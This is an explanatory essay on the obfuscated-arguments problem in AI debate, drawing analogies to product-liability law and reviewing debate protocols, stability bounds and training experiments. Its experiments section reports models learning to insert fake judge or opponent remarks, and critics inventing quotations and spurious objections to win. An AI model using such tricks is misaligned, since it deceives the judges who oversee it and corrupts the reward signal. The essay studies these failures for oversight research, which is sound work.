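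The judge could excuse Bob if he had searched thoroughly and found nothing, much as the earlier order let SCO explain what it could not provide. But a dishonest critic of a correct argument could ask for the same excuse. Wells could compare SCO's answers with what its executives had told the press, and a judge of AI debate would need similar evidence.

### Defects that nobody can name

A court can also let an injured person win without identifying the fault. The California Supreme Court did something like this for Ybarra by relying on *res ipsa loquitur*. The phrase comes from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a passerby. He could not find out why it fell, but barrels do not ordinarily fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

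Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, extends this reasoning to defective products. Judge Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, explains its two requirements. The incident must be "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect", and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale. If both requirements are met, a jury may infer that the product was defective without knowing what the defect was.

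The second requirement is easiest to meet when the product is new. Porter lists earlier cases in which juries could consider an unidentified defect, including one about the steering of a month-old car with 143 miles on it and one about the power cord of a coffee maker used once. A court refused to allow this for a freezer that had worked for eight years.

If a court treated the payment software as a product, the shop might be able to use similar reasoning. Suppose the double charges started within an hour of the update, the shop had changed nothing else, and other shops that installed the update had the same problem. A jury could then reasonably blame the software even if no engineer could find the faulty function.

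Millentine Coates had a harder case. In September 2016, she was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the U.S. Virgin Islands when, she said, its airbags went off without warning and she crashed into a hillside. The computer that controlled the airbags should have recorded the event but had not, and neither side could explain why. It did contain older fault codes, some related to the circuits that set off the airbags. Her expert found these suspicious but could not say that any of the faults had caused the accident. He proposed taking the computer apart and finding and testing a front sensor, but nobody did either.

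In August 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Ford. Porter reasoned that section 3 exists for people who can't examine the product because it is lost or destroyed. Coates still had the car and its computer, so she was "theoretically capable" of finding a specific defect. She argued that the missing crash record was equivalent to losing the evidence, but Porter replied that other evidence remained. In St. John's case, under Georgia law, Judge Selna had let a jury consider an unidentified defect, partly because the car could not record its own failures.

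Porter added that Coates would have lost even if section 3 had applied. The car was fourteen years old, had travelled more than 93,000 miles, and had had three owners and several accidents and repairs, so any defect could have appeared after Ford sold it.

A debate rule based on section 3 would let Bob win without naming the false claim, which protects soundness but weakens completeness whenever the judge infers a flaw that isn't there. If four in five accidents of a certain kind result from a defect, a court that always infers a defect will be wrong in one case out of five. Courts can often judge such frequencies from ordinary experience, but a judge of AI debate may have no idea how often an unusual result means that an argument is wrong.

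Porter's limit on section 3 would make the rule useless against obfuscated arguments. Every step is open to Bob under the first of the four conditions, so he is "theoretically capable" of finding the flaw, even though he lacks the resources to do so. A designer doesn't have to copy this limit. Porter notes that American courts disagree about it, and some have applied the doctrine to products that were still available, usually without much discussion of whether they should. Coates also left two recommended inspections undone, while Bob might be able to show that he had used all his computing power on the search.

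Even so, Bob shouldn't win just because he searched for a flaw and failed to find one, since the same would happen with a correct argument. He needs something like the falling barrel, a sign of error that the judge can see without following the argument. A double charge during a test of the payment software would do, or a proof that Alice's claim about the water pipes implies a perpetual motion machine. Without such a sign, the judge would have to take Bob's word that there is a flaw.

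## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge a flaw in her argument. Since 2023, theorists have proposed changes to the debate rules that would let him either find the flaw or win without finding it. Each change restricts the arguments Alice can make, which also prevents her from defending some true claims.

### Writing out the whole argument

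An obfuscated argument takes Alice little work because she writes out only the splits that Bob follows. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this advantage by requiring her to write out the whole argument.

Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ten-split example, Alice now has to write all 1,024 claims herself, and if she splits them again, her work doubles along with Bob's, while the judge's work hardly grows. One motivating example is an AI system that drafts a long contract. A misplaced comma can cost the parties millions, so every passage matters, but a human judge would have to read only a few sentences.

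People often disagree about whether a step is sound, so a more elaborate version of the procedure uses probabilities. Suppose a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn must exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice excludes one and says that 75% of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

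This version already requires more ratings for fragile arguments. If people's answers to every question shifted by one percentage point, the conclusion of a robust review might shift by about one point too. In a long chain of reasoning, the small shifts can add up to ten points or more. The number of ratings that the proof requires grows with the square of this magnification, so an argument that magnifies errors tenfold needs a hundred times as many.

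The main limitation is that the argument must be short enough to write out and checkable by a person with enough time. To defend the payment software, Alice would have to explain why every function works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. Bob would also have to predict accurately how people would judge each step, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be asking too much of an AI system.

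### Putting a probability on each claim

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to restore the shorter debates. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob is the estimator and says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, not Bob, then has to find a mistake. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
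2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. A random draw based on those probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, which determines whether the main claim holds in that draw. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
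4. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

Suppose Alice offers 32 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each has a 1 in 32 chance of being false. If Alice picks one and says that Bob is too pessimistic about it, she will be right 31 times out of 32 and gain 1/32 of a point each time, but the one time she is wrong, she will lose 31/32 of a point. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying that Bob is too optimistic. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about which sub-claim is false.

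Bob can also avoid contradicting himself, because he gives his probabilities in order and each may depend on how the earlier sub-claims came out. He can say that if the first 31 are all true, the last must be false. Every random draw then contains exactly one false sub-claim, which is consistent with his view that the conclusion is false.

For harder cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always give probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. These probabilities needn't be accurate, as long as Alice cannot profitably bet against them. In the proof, Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely, and his estimates are corrected whenever Alice could exploit them. A limited number of corrections is enough.

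However, each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and isn't too complicated, but training would still have to find it. The bound on Bob's work also grows at least fourfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice makes only a few per round.

The protection against dishonesty holds on average over many questions. An Alice who answers half of them correctly can receive at most slightly more than half the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice. This creates an incentive for honesty in training, but the reward from a single debate isn't reliable evidence of who was right.

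### Stable arguments and the 2026 correction

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose all 32 of her sub-claims are true and her conclusion depends on every one. Bob says the conclusion is false and again gives each sub-claim a 1 in 32 chance of being the false one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only about three percentage points off on any sub-claim, so Alice gains little by exposing any one of his errors.

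Alice therefore needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most a small amount, his probability for the main claim is off by at most ρ times that amount. When the conclusion needs all 32 sub-claims, ρ is 32. When it needs only a majority of 99 true sub-claims, ρ is about 2, because the conclusion fails only if at least 50 are false at once. In software, Alice could offer many overlapping tests, so that her case for the program holds even if a few are uninformative.

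The rewards grow from round to round, so that when Alice finally catches Bob in an error, she gains more than she lost to his earlier lies. But this makes her guaranteed reward small. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels, her guaranteed reward is 1/256 of the largest reward available in the last round.

The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Suppose all 99 papers on a topic are correct, but Bob says there is a 10% chance that 50 of them share a fault, though he can't say which 50. Each paper then has about a 5% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion has a 10% chance. The original definition used the probability of each sub-claim given how the earlier ones had come out. By that measure, Bob's error is large, because once one paper proves wrong, the next has a 50% chance of being wrong too. The definition required arguments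 to survive only small errors, so it did not cover this one.

The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability. By that measure, Bob is only about five points off on each paper, so a stable argument has to withstand his estimate. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version. Only the guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability, so the correction affects which true claims she can defend, but not the protection against false ones.

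### Sampling a majority of papers

Li, Xun and Chen then published a simpler procedure with Brown-Cohen in October 2026. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims and a limit on how sensitive an argument may be to errors in them. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument exceeds the limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that sub-claim. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the claim that remains.

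Li and colleagues use the example of an AI system that has written a social science paper. The question is whether one of its statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 published papers and Alice says that 66 of them, a two-thirds majority, meet this standard. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of choosing one she is wrong about.

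If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, being wrong about one of them would overturn her majority. Bob would have a 1 in 50 chance of picking that paper.

The difference grows quickly with the number of levels. Suppose there are three levels, with each paper's claim resting on another two-thirds majority and each claim in that majority resting on one more. Bob has to pick a false claim three times in a row, which happens about once in 64 debates. If each majority is only 50 out of 99, it happens once in 125,000. To be 99% sure of catching Alice at least once, the judge would need about 290 debates in the first case and about 576,000 in the second. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 checks.

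Some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose the assumption also requires a large enough sample, so a false claim about the sample would defeat the assumption whatever the papers found. Bob should then pick the sample claim about 20% of the time and one of the 66 papers the rest of the time. This gives him at least a 20% chance of picking a false claim, wherever Alice has lied. A standard optimisation method finds the probabilities that maximise this minimum chance.

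Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by the average number of tries Bob needs at that guaranteed chance. He needs about 4 for a two-thirds majority, about 5 with the sample claim added, and 50 for the narrow majority. Mathematicians call this measure fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the corrected measure of stability.

If the conclusion needs every sub-claim, the sensitivity equals the number of sub-claims. With sensitivity limited to 4 and three rounds of debate, such an argument can have at most 64 final claims, while one built from large majorities can have hundreds of thousands.

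Each split in the ten-split argument has a sensitivity of only 2, so it would pass a limit of 4. But if the debate has three rounds, the human would have to judge a claim that still rests on 128 others. If the designer allows ten rounds, Bob's chance of reaching the false claim is still 1 in 1,024. The procedure protects the judge, because Alice loses if her argument doesn't fit within limits that are practical for the designer to check, but it does not help Bob find a flaw hidden in this way. For RSA-2048, Alice could divide the possible factors into four ranges in each round, but she would need 512 rounds to reduce a range to a single number.

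For training, the October procedure improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob can follow the same rule whatever Alice does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice.

The verdict is only as reliable as the agreed rule for combining sub-claims. If the published papers are mostly sound but all miss the same problem, Alice could argue honestly and still win with a wrong conclusion.

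### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also proved that, on one important assumption, no other procedure can do much better. If even the best argument for a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, then any reliable procedure requires asking human judges roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> questions. Reaching the right verdict 90% of the time takes at least 52 questions in the example with two-thirds majorities and at least 100,000 in the example with 50 out of 99. This holds even if the judge can see the entire argument and has help from an honest Bob.

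The proof compares two situations in which the argument looks the same and people would give the same answers to all but a small set of questions. The differences on those questions are enough to change the conclusion. A judge who asks too few questions will probably miss all of these and get the same answers in both situations.

The assumption is that human judgment is a black box, or oracle, that the judge's procedure can query but not inspect. The stronger methods for checking a single AI system require reading the code behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They hope that a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption might work, or that a future procedure could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

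The proof allows a small set of answers to change while all the others stay the same, but real answers are connected, as conservation of energy connects the water pipes to the rest of physics. A procedure that could use such connections might need far fewer questions. An experiment that tests the conclusion directly also avoids the bound, because the judge no longer depends on Alice's argument.

### True arguments that still lose

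In 2025, Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. She had always seen it as a problem of completeness, and a true claim still loses if the only known arguments for it are long and fragile. According to another comment in the same discussion, the stability requirement rules out any proof in which every step must be correct.

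Barnes also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* a little misleading. The July 2026 version keeps it, although the abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that true claims can lose. Alice may answer every sub-question correctly, but if she can combine the answers only in unstable ways, the procedure rejects her argument. They reply that this is necessary because the procedure can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Alice needs to find only one stable argument, and training should lead her to it because she will tend to lose with unstable ones. They also think people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgments. Scientists who combine the results of several studies often leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

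This reply is good for a review of scientific papers but weaker for mathematics, where a chain of a thousand steps can be trustworthy because each step is almost certain. Irving and his colleagues wrote a version of the main theorem on probabilistic judgments from 2023 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One wrong step would invalidate the proof, but that is little reason to doubt the theorem. However, a debate is unnecessary when a computer can check the whole argument.

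The hardest cases are informal arguments that depend on many steps, such as the reasoning behind an engineering design. Some suspicion of them is reasonable, since experts can miss errors even in a written proof, as happened with the first version of the prover-estimator theorem. But rules that reject every such argument would lose many correct ones, and nobody knows what share of those could be rebuilt in a stable form. Brown-Cohen and Irving said in their post that their work did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

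### Independent evidence and chains of reasoning in court

Alice can always build a stable argument if there is enough independent evidence for each judgment it relies on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this by adapting a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. In his method, several parts do the same job, and the machine uses the majority result.

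Many lawsuits rest on this kind of evidence. To show that the supplier's software caused the double charges, the shop might use the bank's records, its own server logs, complaints from other shops, a bug report and a test result. If each is 90% likely to point to the right answer, and their errors are independent, a majority of the five will be right 99% of the time. If the shop's case instead depends on five steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%.

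| Independent pieces of evidence or steps, each 90% likely to be right | Chance that a majority are right | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% | 59% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 31% |
| 21 | More than 99.999% | 11% |

The newer procedures suit such cases much better than the 2018 rule that one flaw defeats an argument, because the shop can lose one or two of its indications without losing the debate.

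The judge still has to know that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking people about each piece separately can't establish this, because independence also depends on how the evidence came about. For example, the complaints from other shops might all come from a rumour on one online forum. The agreement between STRmix and the traditional analysis of Caneiro's jeans gives some protection against an error in the program, but none against an innocent transfer of DNA, because that would affect both analyses.

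Lawyers in court routinely question witnesses about where their information came from. AI debaters could argue about this too, and the honest debater could look specifically for a common source. But if the sources are hard to trace, that dispute could become another argument with a flaw neither side can find.

Chains in which every step is necessary do not transfer as well. A civil claimant often has to prove several things, such as a defect, a loss and a causal link between them, and loses if any one is unproven. AI debate can handle a chain this short. If a two-thirds majority of independent evidence supports each of the three elements, Bob has at least a 1 in 12 chance of picking a false claim.

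The supplier's twenty honest witnesses are a more serious problem, because its conclusion depends on every statement being true. Courts have no general rule against arguments this fragile. Under Rule 702, a court considers whether an expert's methods are reliable, not how many errors the conclusion could survive. In the October procedure with a limit of 4, the supplier could not offer all twenty statements at once, but it could group them over three rounds. A few dozen debates would then usually reach the false statement. If the conclusion depended on a million statements, Bob would need about a million debates, and the designer would probably have to reject the argument whether or not it was true.

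### Experiments with trained models

No experiment with trained models appears to have tested obfuscation itself. The most relevant experiment, an August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

More importantly, debate prevented crude ways of fooling the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent, and by the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks did not appear when the model trained against a critic, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

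These results are encouraging for debate, but they provide little evidence about untraceable flaws. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. It also ruled only on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a critic that could not find the mistake in a solution could work out the correct answer and present that instead. Critics cannot do this for the questions that most need a debate. Training also gave the model little incentive to learn obfuscation, because simpler tricks earned a high reward.

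One of the additional tests came closer. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics in two ways. Critics trained only to say whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but critics trained to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position, because it knows the answer is wrong but can't persuade the judge. But Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judge was stubborn or inconsistent, and they did not report whether the critics could locate the errors. If the critics could, the difficulty was a confused judge rather than an obfuscated argument.

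The critics could also be dishonest. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the model of misreading the question. Letting the model reply made the judge more reliable again. Kenton and colleagues report that in another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, training raised the model's accuracy but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections. This is a failure of completeness caused by a gullible judge rather than a hidden flaw.

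Experiments without training leave the same gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Obfuscation causes trouble in later rounds, as the debaters narrow the dispute, so a format in which nearly all the benefit comes from one critique is unlikely to reveal it. The paper distinguishes its format from the procedures that address obfuscated arguments.

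A direct test would need wrong arguments whose flaws the researchers know but the debaters have trouble finding. The researchers could then measure how often the honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, how often it can locate the flaw, and how often it wins anyway. They would also need long, correct arguments for comparison, because a judge who rejects every argument would score perfectly on the wrong ones.

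The discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post includes a proposal for testing how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Both debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who can't see it, has to decide whether the proof uses another particular theorem. The dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater can't refute it by finding a mathematical error and has to argue about which proof a textbook would be more likely to choose. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.
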